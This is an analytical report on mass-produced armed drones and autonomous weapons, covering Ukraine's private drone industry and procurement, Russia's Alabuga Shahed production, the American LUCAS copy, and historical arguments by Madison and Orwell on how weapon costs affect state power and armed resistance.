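# Mass-produced drones and autonomous weapons: private supply, state control and armed resistance

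## What armed drones are and why their cost matters for political control

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew on board that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. States have flown armed drones for decades, but the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 turned them into a mass product. Factories and workshops now make them by the million, and software is taking over parts of the flying and aiming. Both changes bear on the old political question of how many people a ruler needs to use force and how many it takes to resist. The practical questions are whether private firms can supply these weapons at scale, and whether an armed population could hold out against a state or a firm that controls them.

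### Kinds of armed drone

The smallest common kind is the FPV (first-person view) drone. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera through a headset and steers the drone into a soldier, a vehicle or a dugout, where it explodes. More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPVs, and the smallest models start at 15,000 to 20,000 hryvnias, a few hundred dollars, according to razomua.media's *Cost as a Strategic Tool*. FPVs and other drones played a part in up to 80% of the Russian targets hit, according to Ukrainian estimates cited by Small Wars Journal (2026).

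A heavy multicopter, such as Ukraine's Nemesis, is a larger drone with several rotors that drops its load and flies home. Users have fitted the Nemesis with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, so that its range depends on its battery rather than on the pilot's line of sight, according to *UAVs* (2026) by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute.

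One-way attack drones fly to a target, often a distant one, and explode there. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. It can travel about 2,000 kilometres and resembles a slow, cheap cruise missile. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that advances in guidance and propulsion are making these drones increasingly similar to short-range missiles.

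Large reusable drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper are designed to release their weapons and return to a runway. James Page notes in *Clear Warning*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that the United States had reportedly lost 24 Reapers in its war with Iran by 10 April 2026. Page would keep the word "drone" for aircraft that return and call the Shahed a "loitering munition", although common usage calls both drones. The distinction is useful for working out costs, because an aircraft that survives its mission spreads its price over many flights.

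### From remote pilot to autonomous weapon

An ordinary FPV drone depends on its pilot until the moment of impact. Video and commands travel by radio or fibre-optic cable, and an enemy can jam, or block, the radio signals. A basic Shahed flies without a pilot to coordinates its crew enters before launch, though jammed or faked satellite signals can still send it off course.

Automated terminal guidance comes next. A person picks the target through the camera, and software steers the last stretch, where the radio link is most likely to fail because hills and buildings get in the way as the drone descends. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that both armies already use this "last mile" software in several models. Other drones rely on software for more of the flight. The Hornet, from the American company Perennial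 Autonomy, has two cameras for its pilot but can apparently fly itself once over Russian-held territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

None of this makes a weapon autonomous. The usual legal test, from the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), is whether the weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Once someone has switched it on, it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. A weapon that only locks on to a target a person has already chosen does not meet the test. The US Defense Department similarly defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further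 intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari 2026).

Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC's covers landmines and some ships' defensive guns, such as the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and finds, tracks and fires on its targets by itself. Militaries have mostly used such systems against missiles, radars and warships, often from a fixed position, with a person supervising who could call off the attack. Cheap autonomous weapons that fly into a city, by contrast, are new.

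On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three people. Its operators had chosen the gas station, but according to the officials and drone experts whom Kramer interviewed, software chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. Investigators found no antennas in the wreckage, but they found an Nvidia minicomputer, of a type that costs a few hundred dollars, and unencrypted code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of module from photographs, but the account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. If they read it correctly, the drone only just meets the Red Cross test, because people still chose the place.

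Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

Swarms would need even fewer operators per drone, because the drones coordinate with one another through software and one crew can direct many. IISS reports that Ukrainian officials doubt autonomous swarms will arrive soon, but it also lists some hints of simple coordination. In one attack, several Russian V2U drones circled together before they struck, and bright markings on their wings may have helped them keep track of each other.

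### Automating the factory and automating the strike

Drones can be automated in production, which reduces the number of workers needed per weapon, or in use, which reduces the number of operators needed per strike. Discussions of "automated" drones often confuse the two, but either can advance far without the other. For example, a drone that flies itself may be soldered by hand. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Russia expanded its Shahed drone output with labourers from Africa and parts from China.

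The political effects also differ, because automating a drone factory removes workers who might strike or slow the line, while automating the use of drones removes soldiers who might refuse to fire.

A single formula helps to keep the two apart:

**cost per successful strike = (d + k) ÷ p**

Here *d* is the price of the drone and its warhead. For a reusable drone, *d* is the share of its price that one flight uses up, plus the price of the munition. *k* is the crew's cost per sortie for pay, transport and equipment, and *p* is the probability that a sortie hits its target. Dividing by *p* accounts for misses, because a crew that hits one time in four must fly an average of four sorties per hit.

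In an invented example, a drone costs $600, a crew of three spends an hour on each sortie, and their labour costs $150 in total. If one sortie in four succeeds, each successful strike costs an average of $750 ÷ 0.25, or $3,000, and takes 12 hours of labour. Each row of the table changes one thing and keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Invented case | d | k | p | Cost per successful strike | Crew-hours per successful strike |
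|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers to impact | $600 | $150 | 1/4 | $3,000 | 12 |
| Add automated terminal guidance | $750 | $150 | 1/2 | $1,800 | 6 |
| One crew directs three drones at once | $750 | $50 | 1/2 | $1,600 | 2 |
| Factory halves the drone's price | $375 | $50 | 1/2 | $850 | 2 |

Letting one crew direct three drones saves only $200 per strike, but it cuts the labour by two-thirds. Halving the factory price saves far more money but doesn't change the number of operators. A ruler short of cash would therefore want cheaper drones, while a ruler short of loyal soldiers would want drones that need fewer operators.

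The real cost per target struck is hard to estimate. CSIS assumed a Shahed costs $35,000 and succeeds about 10% of the time, which gives roughly $350,000 per target struck, compared with about $1 million for the most cost-effective Russian missile. The calculation leaves out the cost of crews. Published guesses at the Shahed's price range from $20,000 to $80,000, which at the same success rate would put the cost per target struck between $200,000 and $800,000. The strike data, from 2022 to 2024, also mix real Shaheds with cheaper decoys. The hits are not equivalent either, because the missile carries about twenty times the Shahed's payload.

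The enemy can also lower *p*. If jamming cut the success rate in the table's first row from one in four to one in twenty, the cost of a strike would rise from $3,000 to $15,000 with no change to the drone. According to IISS, FPV operators complain of low hit rates, bad weather and jamming, and in many cases they think precise artillery fire would be faster and cheaper if they had it. The section on automated targeting covers measured hit rates from Ukraine and the crews behind them.

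### Madison's arithmetic

The number of people needed to carry out a strike matters politically as well as financially. James Madison gave the classic explanation in January 1788, in an essay defending the proposed US Constitution. Its opponents feared that a federal government would raise an army and crush the states with it. Madison thought voters would never let this happen, but for the sake of argument he assumed an army as large as the country could support and entirely devoted to the federal government. He then estimated how many soldiers it would have.

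In *Federalist, no. 46*, Madison estimated that the largest standing army any country could support was one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. In the United States, that meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. He wrote that a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose them, which would outnumber the soldiers by roughly 17 to 20 to one.

Lanchester's laws, a set of equations for attrition in battle, give a rough estimate of how good the soldiers would have to be to make up for being outnumbered. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses these laws to help explain how cheap drones have changed warfare. When every fighter can aim at every enemy, a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each fighter times the *square* of their number. An army outnumbered 17 to one therefore breaks even only if each soldier is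 worth about 280 militiamen. The true figure would be far lower, because half a million militiamen would never all fight in one place. But the square matters for drones because it makes extra numbers much more valuable than extra skill. If each soldier had 17 drones that each fought as well as a militiaman, the citizens' advantage would disappear on paper.

Madison's argument relied on organization as well as numbers. His militia had officers "chosen from among themselves" and state governments to unite and direct it. He said only that it was "not certain" that the peoples of Europe would fail to throw off their rulers if they had arms alone, but he was sure they would succeed if they also had local governments and officers of their own.

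Madison's allies were less confident in militias. Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay all wrote these essays under the name Publius, and elsewhere in the series Publius argues that only a professional army can defeat a professional army. The University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias* supports that view, stating that militias alone would have lost the War of Independence. Kopel judges in *Federalist No. 46* that Madison's other premise, that Americans would never consent to a powerful permanent military, held for about a century and a half.

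Madison also assumed, for argument's sake, that the soldiers would obey. Soldiers sometimes refuse, as in Bangladesh in 2024, and a ruler who depends on thousands of them has to worry about that. Replacing an operator with software removes one more person who could refuse.

### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell complained that the newspapers had skipped the urgent question about the new bomb: "How difficult are these things to manufacture?" He argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is costly or hard to make tend towards despotism, while "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He admitted that this rule had exceptions, but used it to class tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

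His best evidence was the musket, which was fairly effective and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere. He credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was harder to make, but it was still cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. He thought every later advance had favoured the state over the individual, and that only a way of fighting that did not depend on huge concentrations of industrial plant might reverse the trend.

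Like a musket, an FPV is cheap, and small workshops can assemble it. Page, writing for RUSI, judges that even the Shahed suits cottage industry as well as large factories. But a musket lasts for years, while an FPV is usually gone after one flight, so anyone fighting with FPVs needs a steady supply. That supply depends on parts from other people's factories, since a village workshop can assemble a drone but cannot make its chips. IISS doubts that even Russia or Ukraine could keep up its present output without affordable off-the-shelf microelectronics, motors and batteries. The drone therefore fits neither side of Orwell's distinction, because it is cheap to buy but depends on heavy industry to be produced in large numbers.

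Orwell wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", but only "so long as there is no answer to it". Several defences against drones already exist. In Ukraine, jammers and counter-jammers can change within days, so a stockpile of drones that worked in spring may be useless by autumn. Ukrainian interceptor drones cost about $1,000 each, according to RUSI, which makes them economical against a Shahed but not against a $400 FPV drone.

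A deeper difficulty with applying the rule relates to Madison's argument. Cheap muskets helped the many because each musket needed a person to carry it, so the side with more willing people could field more muskets. When a cheap weapon needs hardly anyone to operate it, a side no longer needs more people to field more weapons. The low price then helps whoever can buy the most, which may well be the state or a company.

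A drone's price therefore cannot show whom it favours. That depends on who makes it, who pays for it, how many people are needed to get it from the factory to the strike, and who can disable it by withholding parts, a satellite link or a software update. It also depends on what the drone has achieved once delivered, which is often much less than was promised in the orders and factory plans.

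## Ukraine: private firms making ten million drones a year

Ukraine is the largest test of whether private firms can supply armed drones in large numbers. Its arms industry fell apart after the Soviet collapse and made only a few hundred drones in 2022, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the country was making 10 million drones a year and planned to reach 20 million with foreign support, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*. Private companies own the factories, but nearly all these companies depend on one customer, the Ukrainian state.

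### From one million to ten million

At the end of 2023, Zelensky announced the first target, about a million drones a year, and many people were sceptical. Ukraine beat it in 2024, making about 2.2 million drones of various types, according to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw.

The usual figure for 2025 covers only expected deliveries of FPV drones to the armed forces. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, expected them to receive 3 million by the end of that year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). The figure leaves out bombers, reconnaissance drones and any drones still in warehouses.

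In January 2026 more than 160 companies had the capacity to build over 8 million FPVs a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). They could produce that many only if someone paid for every drone. Deliveries in 2025 totalled 3 million, so either well over half the capacity was idle or much of it was very new.

Zelensky's figure of 10 million is harder to classify. In June 2026, after meetings at the G7 summit in France, he presented it as a plan, saying Ukraine was due to make about 10 million drones "during this year" and could double that (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). A month later he gave the same number as current annual output, and TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* treats it as manufacturing capacity. It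 cannot have been a count of drones made in 2026, because the year was only half over. Zelensky also had a reason to choose a high number, since he wanted allies to pay for the doubling.

Two November 2026 estimates of Ukraine's drone production for the year disagree. The Wall Street Journal's figure, as Meduza relays it, is about 7 million drones of all kinds, which is about 3 million short of 10 million. Yehor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, estimated 8 to 9 million FPVs alone, without bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors, in an interview that the news agency РБК-Україна summarized in *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. If he is right, Ukraine may well reach 10 million drones of all kinds. Neither number is an audited count. Firsov gave a personal estimate, and the Journal's figure may simply repeat the 2026 plan for 7 million described in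 Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.

In the first half of 2026, the state's Defence Procurement Agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, twice the value of a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). That is about $8 billion (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year*, 2026). The contracts must cover far fewer drones than the almost 17 million that the money would buy if all were the simplest FPVs at 20,000 hryvnias each, because the agency also orders more expensive FPVs and larger drones.

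In October the ministry announced that its agency had already ordered 54% more FPVs than in all of 2025 and that FPV deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times, according to h.ua's summary, *Міноборони* (2026). *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) misstates the second figure in its title. The ministry was describing deliveries, not production, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%. The growth rates are also of little use without totals. Applied to the 2.4 million FPVs that the agency delivered in 2025, a 54% rise gives about 3.7 million and a 3.7-fold rise gives nearly 9 million.

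Sales through DOT-Chain Defence, the state's online weapons marketplace, allow a better check. h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) reports that the marketplace delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items between its launch in July 2025 and November 2026, and supplied one in five of the drones the agency bought. Even if every item was a drone, the agency bought about 7.5 million in some 15 months, or roughly 6 million a year. Purchases sped up during that period, and the army gets some drones elsewhere, so 7 to 9 million for 2026 looks plausible. Reaching ten million would require very high purchases late in the year or many drones from outside the agency.

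Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council credits FPVs with over 60% of Russian losses in 2025. Firsov says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 men early in the war to between two and four, because drones can catch almost anyone who moves. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side. Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPVs in 2026, 3 million more than the year before. Ukraine's output may therefore be keeping it level with Russia rather than putting it ahead.

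### The firms and their prices

Starting a drone company in Ukraine has been unusually easy. Ark Robotics began without a government contract or approval, and just over a year later it had raised more than $1 million and released 20 updated versions of its first drone, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Kyiv Is Relying On Free Market To Add Weapons* (2024). The government encouraged such start-ups with tax cuts, deregulation and grants. OSW counted 41 new aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. It names Flash Tech, Smart Machinery Solutions, Robotics Distribution and UMO Ukraine as the most notable drone makers to emerge since the invasion.

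The average firm is small. Three million FPVs a year from 160 companies comes to about 19,000 each, or roughly 50 a day. If every factory ran at full capacity, the average would still be only about 140 a day. The leading firms make many more than the average, and the smallest make only a handful.

The share of assembly done by hand is uncertain, because official figures cover companies and drones, not workers or machines, but it is probably high. A workshop that makes 50 drones a day and keeps changing the design has little reason to buy an automated production line. Companies also complain about a shortage of skilled workers, although they may mean engineers as much as assemblers.

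Having so many small producers seems to make quality harder to control, at least for newer models. Soldiers badly want fibre-optic FPVs, which are immune to radio jamming, but Ukraine has struggled to make them in large numbers or to a consistent standard, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). A serviceman with the call sign Mukha described how his unit risked its vehicle and crew to haul faulty drones out and return with working ones. The statistics still count a faulty drone as delivered, even though the unit can't use it.

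The average item bought through the marketplace costs much more than a basic FPV, which costs 15,000 to 20,000 hryvnias. In its first year the marketplace delivered over 1.2 million items for 69.2 billion hryvnias, or about 58,000 hryvnias ($1,300) per item, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Более миллиона дронов получили военные за год из-за DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). Between August and November 2026 it added roughly 300,000 items for 31 billion hryvnias, an average of around 100,000 hryvnias per item.

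The marketplace also sells ground robots, jamming equipment and munitions, and its catalogue grew by about half in those months. Units may therefore have bought larger items, so the increase doesn't show that the price of an FPV nearly doubled. The cost of fibre-optic drones did rise, however. World prices for optical fibre climbed so fast in 2026 that the ministry introduced a way to adjust contract values, so that manufacturers would keep signing contracts and delivering drones.

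### How a drone reaches a unit

Drones reach the front by several routes, which differ mainly in who chooses the model.

**Central contracts** supply most of these drones. Since March 2026, officials have first ranked drones by performance, using combat data from several digital systems, including records of confirmed strikes and marketplace orders. The General Staff combines this ranking with requests from units to draw up a list of models and quantities, and the Defence Procurement Agency signs contracts with the makers. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP (2026), had recommended changes because it saw a risk of corruption when officials decide which drones the army needs.

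For some types of drone, the agency holds **closed tenders**, in which companies bid to meet a technical specification from the General Staff. In September 2026 the manufacturer General Cherry complained that the specification in a tender for fibre-optic drones might have been written to fit one product, and called the procedure illegal. Serhii Sternenko, a prominent volunteer, accused the company of trying to wreck the tender and paying for Telegram posts to help. The ministry defended its choice of procedure and the purchase is to go ahead, according to LB.ua's *Скандал навколо тендера на оптоволоконні дрони* (2026).

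Military units choose items from the online marketplace's catalogue and spend their share of the state budget on them. They don't have to file a paper request or wait for a long chain of approvals, and the procurement agency handles the documents and pays the manufacturer (InternetUA, *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів*, 2026). Items in stock arrive in eight days on average, and advance orders take about a month and a half.

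The marketplace began as an experiment with 12 brigades, and by October 2026 more than 500 units could use it, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026). About 300 manufacturers compete there on service and delivery speed as well as price. But the ministry has started moving purchases to tenders decided mainly by lowest price. This may save money, but it would also take the choice of drone away from the people who fly them and know which ones fail.

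Units earn **points for confirmed hits**, which they spend on equipment. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* that they had bought 160 ground robots of one type this way by December 2025. In January 2026 Zelensky attended the presentation of "E-Points", which the office of the President of Ukraine (2026) described as a way to assess how effective drone units are. The scheme sends equipment to crews that use it well, but a unit with few drones has fewer chances to earn more. A newer pilot project, "Basic Level", partly compensates for this by guaranteeing a minimum monthly supply to units that hold a sector of the front.

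Finally, **commanders can order equipment themselves or accept it as a donation**. Nico Woods, a former US Navy officer who advised Ukraine on defence production, partly blames this freedom for the industry's fragmentation, according to Коммерсантъ's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the Wall Street Journal article. More than 1,300 companies now share the available funding, which holds back the most promising ones. Charities also buy on a useful scale. The Prytula Foundation, for example, has paid for interceptor drones at under $2,000 each.

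Donations are the closest thing to demand that does not depend on the state, but they supplied less than a fifth of the FPVs the army expected in 2025. The procurement agency delivered 2.4 million of the expected 3 million, leaving at most 600,000 from all other sources, including other state programmes. Volunteers mattered a great deal when the army had few drones, but they could not have paid for an industry of this size.

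### Money, parts and labour

For most of the war, money has been the tightest limit on Ukraine's drone supply. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy* reports that Ukrainian manufacturers ran at 37% of capacity in 2024. OSW reported in 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPVs a month but needed about 2,500. Manufacturers had spare capacity while brigades lacked drones, which suggests that there was too little money to buy more.

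By late 2026 that explanation was no longer complete. Powers reported that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused in October. Factories cannot use a pledge until it becomes a contract, and if the contract arrives late in the year, they cannot build the drones that year. UNITED24 Media reported a survey by the industry association TFUA in which 70% of drone firms called stable contracts key to their survival. Manufacturers also need capital to buy machines and rent space before they sell any drones, and so many firms compete for investment that few get enough to grow.

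Labour and safety would matter more in any attempt to reach 20 million. Many skilled workers have gone abroad or are fighting, and the army is drafting technicians, who take time to train. Russian missiles hit industrial cities such as Dnipro and Kharkiv, and power cuts interrupt production. Meduza reports that landlords are reluctant to let space to drone makers because they do not want their buildings to become targets.

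Shortages of parts limit production of some models more than others. Optical fibre became a bottleneck as prices rose, and Ukraine still relies on China for many motors and cameras, which a later section covers. But for ordinary FPVs, the unused capacity in 2024 and rapid growth since then suggest that companies could get enough parts when they had orders. That could change suddenly if a supplier cut them off.

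The industry can respond quickly to a clear need when funding is steady, as it did with interceptor drones. According to the National Security and Defense Council, production capacity grew eightfold, more than 20 companies entered the field, and they made 100,000 interceptors in 2025. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026* (2026) reports that the armed forces received twice as many in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

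### Private factories, public money

The Wall Street Journal described Ukraine's approach in 2024 as "hypercapitalist", which is fair for the supply side. Founders started companies without asking permission, hundreds of firms tried different designs, and soldiers' choices helped sort the good designs from the bad. A single state arsenal would probably not have gone through 20 versions of one drone in about a year.

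On the demand side, Ukraine's drone industry is closer to a planned economy with many contractors. The state decides how much to buy, pays for most of it, ranks the products and controls the combat data used to rank them. In 2025, over 70% of its weapons spending went to domestic producers. A company whose drone drops off the General Staff's list can still try to sell to individual units through the marketplace, but the same agency pays for those purchases.

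Allies fund a large part of this production. Under the "Danish model", foreign governments pay for Ukraine's contracts with its own manufacturers. This brought in about $1.4 billion in 2025, around 10% of the value of annual production, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Engineers, missile strikes and high technology* (2026). Grey Dynamics gives $6 billion for the same scheme. That figure is close to the $6.7 billion that the National Security and Defense Council reports for all foreign support to the arms industry that year, so it probably includes other programmes. If Ukrainska Pravda's percentage is right, the industry produced about $14 billion worth of weapons, and foreign support equalled nearly half of that.

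The companies cannot easily escape this dependence by exporting, because selling weapons abroad requires the state's permission and the army has first claim on what they make. Many are trying to set up abroad instead. The start-up Ark Robotics now has its headquarters and a factory in Estonia. Swarmer, which writes software for autonomous drones, has moved to Texas, and other firms are starting production in Britain and Germany. Oleg Rogynskyy, head of the drone company Uforce, told the Journal that every major Ukrainian company wants a foothold in the West to get funding and reach bigger markets. The buyers there are also mostly governments, so companies that expand abroad gain customers but still depend on states.

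Ukraine therefore shows that private firms can make millions of armed drones a year for a government that pays for them and lets soldiers report which ones work. It is much weaker evidence that a firm could do so on its own. Most of these companies would have no buyer without the state's orders, and a government that turned against a company could stop its contracts, block its exports or draft its staff.

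An armed movement would not need millions of drones, however. An average Ukrainian firm made 19,000 FPVs in 2025, which was less than 1% of what the army received but would give a militia of a few thousand people several drones per fighter. One ordinary-sized workshop could supply that many if someone paid for them, the parts kept arriving and the authorities could not reach the building.

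## The Shahed design: the same drone from Iran, Russia and the United States

A small workshop can assemble FPVs, but a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres needs a body about three metres long, a petrol engine and its own navigation. Iran, Russia and the United States all make such a drone to the same basic design. Iran's comes from a company tied to the Revolutionary Guards, Russia's mostly from a state-run industrial zone, and America's from a private firm in Arizona. Because the designs are so similar, comparing the three is a fair test of how much it matters who owns the factory.

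### From Iran to Russia

Shahed Aviation Industries, which works for the aerospace arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, designed the Shahed-136. The drone has a triangular wing, a propeller at the back and a warhead in the nose. Russia first fired the drones at Ukraine in September 2022, under the name Geran-2, and was then importing them whole.

Russia soon bought the means to build its own Shaheds. In August 2023 the Washington Post described leaked documents that set a target of 6,000 drones by 2025. Under the plan, Russian workers would first assemble Iranian kits, then make the bodies, and finally build almost the entire drone.

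Later leaks put Iran's price at about $193,000 per drone if Russia ordered 6,000, and about $290,000 if it ordered 2,000. Even the lower price is more than twice $80,000, the highest common estimate of what a Shahed costs to make. Presumably Iran was charging for its know-how, and could charge more because Russia was in a hurry and had no other supplier.

### Alabuga

The Russian plant is in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A state-owned company runs the zone. The carbon fibre for the drones' bodies comes from Alabuga-Volokno, part of the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, which is the only Russian producer, according to ForUA's *РФ збільшує виробництво реактивних дронів* (2026). A second state-owned manufacturer, Kupol, builds the same type of drone elsewhere under the name Garpiya.

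Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN that Alabuga made 2,738 Shahed-type drones in 2023 (about 230 a month) and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024 (640 a month). By mid-2025, Ukrainian estimates put production across Russia at roughly 2,700 a month. In October 2026, BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі понад 3000 бензинових* put Alabuga's monthly capacity at more than 3,000 petrol-driven Shaheds and more than 3,500 of the newer jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5. All of these figures come from Ukrainian sources, and the October 2026 figures are for capacity, not output.

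The jet figure is also hard to interpret, because the headline gives a monthly rate only for the petrol drones. Politico's estimate, relayed by ForUA, is that all of Russia makes more than 36,000 Shahed and Geran drones a year. That is about 3,000 a month, which the petrol drones alone would account for. If Alabuga could also make 3,500 jets a month, its capacity would be about 78,000 drones a year, more than double Politico's figure for the whole country. The 3,500 may be a yearly total, or the two estimates may disagree.

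The site is still growing. In September 2026, *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) relayed a report in the German newspaper Bild of an expansion covering over 1,000 hectares, with production buildings, warehouses and transport links. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) reported five new production halls.

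Leaked Rosatom documents describe a carbon-fibre expansion that could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type drones by a further 78% by 2029, according to *Russia’s secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026). The plant would make an extra 500 tonnes of fibre a year, enough for about 28,000 drones at 18 kilograms each. But this assumes that all the extra fibre goes into drones and that the supply of engines, electronics and warheads keeps up. Vivdych's headline makes a narrower claim, about drone *bodies* only.

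The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that about 200 women aged 18 to 22, most of them from African countries, were building drones at Alabuga alongside Russian vocational students as young as 16. Recruiters had used social media to offer the women a free flight and a work-study programme in fields such as hospitality. Some learned only on arrival that they would be making drones. Women described long hours, constant surveillance and chemicals that damaged their skin. The Russian students attend a college that belongs to the Alabuga zone, so their education and their job depend on the same employer.

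Teenagers whose courses depend on the plant, and foreigners who depend on it for their visas and housing, cannot easily strike or quit. By hiring them, Alabuga has reduced the risk that workers will refuse to do the work, without automating much of it.

The cost per drone has fallen as output has grown. According to Ukrainian intelligence figures that CNN published in 2025, Russia paid about $200,000 per drone in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure is roughly what Iran charged, while the 2025 figure is closer to a factory cost, so efficiency doesn't explain the whole drop. CSIS assumed only $35,000 per drone when it calculated the cost of Russian strikes.

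Estimates of how much of the drone is now Russian are just as uncertain. A Western intelligence source told CNN in 2025 that about 90% of the production stages took place in Russia. The share of Russian parts could be far lower, since even the production line for the airframes came from China, according to a CSIS study cited by BlackSeaNews.

### LUCAS, the American copy

SpektreWorks, the Arizona firm, first showed its version in July 2025 and called it LUCAS, for Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. The firm reverse-engineered it from a Shahed recovered from the battlefield in Ukraine, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program*. SpektreWorks already sold a Shahed lookalike, the FLM 136, as a practice target for air-defence crews. According to Parsch (2025), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, LUCAS is most likely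 the FLM 136 with a warhead added.

This would help explain how quickly LUCAS reached the armed forces. On 3 December 2025, less than five months after the unveiling, US Central Command announced that it had sent its first squadron of one-way attack drones to the Middle East. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that a LUCAS has also taken off from a warship, the USS Santa Barbara.

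The first confirmed combat use of LUCAS, the American drone based on Iran's Shahed, was on 28 February 2026, in the opening American strikes on Iran (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the drones "work very well so far" but declined to discuss their targets, so outsiders cannot estimate *p*, the share of sorties that hit.

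LUCAS is smaller than the Shahed, the drone it copies. The FLM 136 weighs at most 81.5 kilograms, compared with about 200 for a Shahed. LUCAS has a reported range of around 800 kilometres, while a Shahed can fly 2,000. TechSpot gives the weight of the LUCAS warhead as 20 to 40 pounds (9 to 18 kilograms), well under half that of a standard Shahed warhead. Inside Unmanned Systems puts the price of LUCAS at around $35,000, while DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* gives $55,000 or less.

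American officials prefer to compare LUCAS with missiles. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs at least $2 million, as much as 36 to 57 LUCAS drones. But it also carries about 1,000 pounds of warhead, as much as 25 to 50 of the drones together, so LUCAS is not much cheaper per pound of warhead. LUCAS saves money against many small targets, such as radars or parked aircraft, that don't each need a Tomahawk.

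The stock of LUCAS drones was small at the start of the war. "We're not producing tens of thousands of these," Michael told DefenseScoop. "They're in the dozens." The drone was not in full-rate production, and the Pentagon had shipped what it had. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported a plan to mass-produce it. In November the Pentagon said it had delivered over 25,000 systems to Central Command during the year, but that total covers every kind of drone and counter-drone equipment, so it does not show how many LUCAS drones were delivered.

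The Pentagon doesn't want to depend on SpektreWorks. According to the newsletter article *LUCAS*, Colonel Nicholas Law, a Pentagon official, said that the firm is not the sole manufacturer and that the design suits mass production by several companies. The only other company the article names in that passage, Griffon Aerospace, is a possible second supplier, but it is offering its own Shahed derivative, the Arrowhead, rather than the SpektreWorks drone.

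LUCAS may also come to need fewer operators. In May 2026 the software company Shield AI announced that the Pentagon had chosen its Hivemind program to fly the drones in coordinated groups, with one person commanding a swarm (DefenseScoop, 2026). Shield AI planned a demonstration for the autumn and would not say whether the selection was tied to an existing contract. Crews have not yet used Hivemind to fly LUCAS in combat, so this capability remains a company claim.

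### Machina's factory in a container

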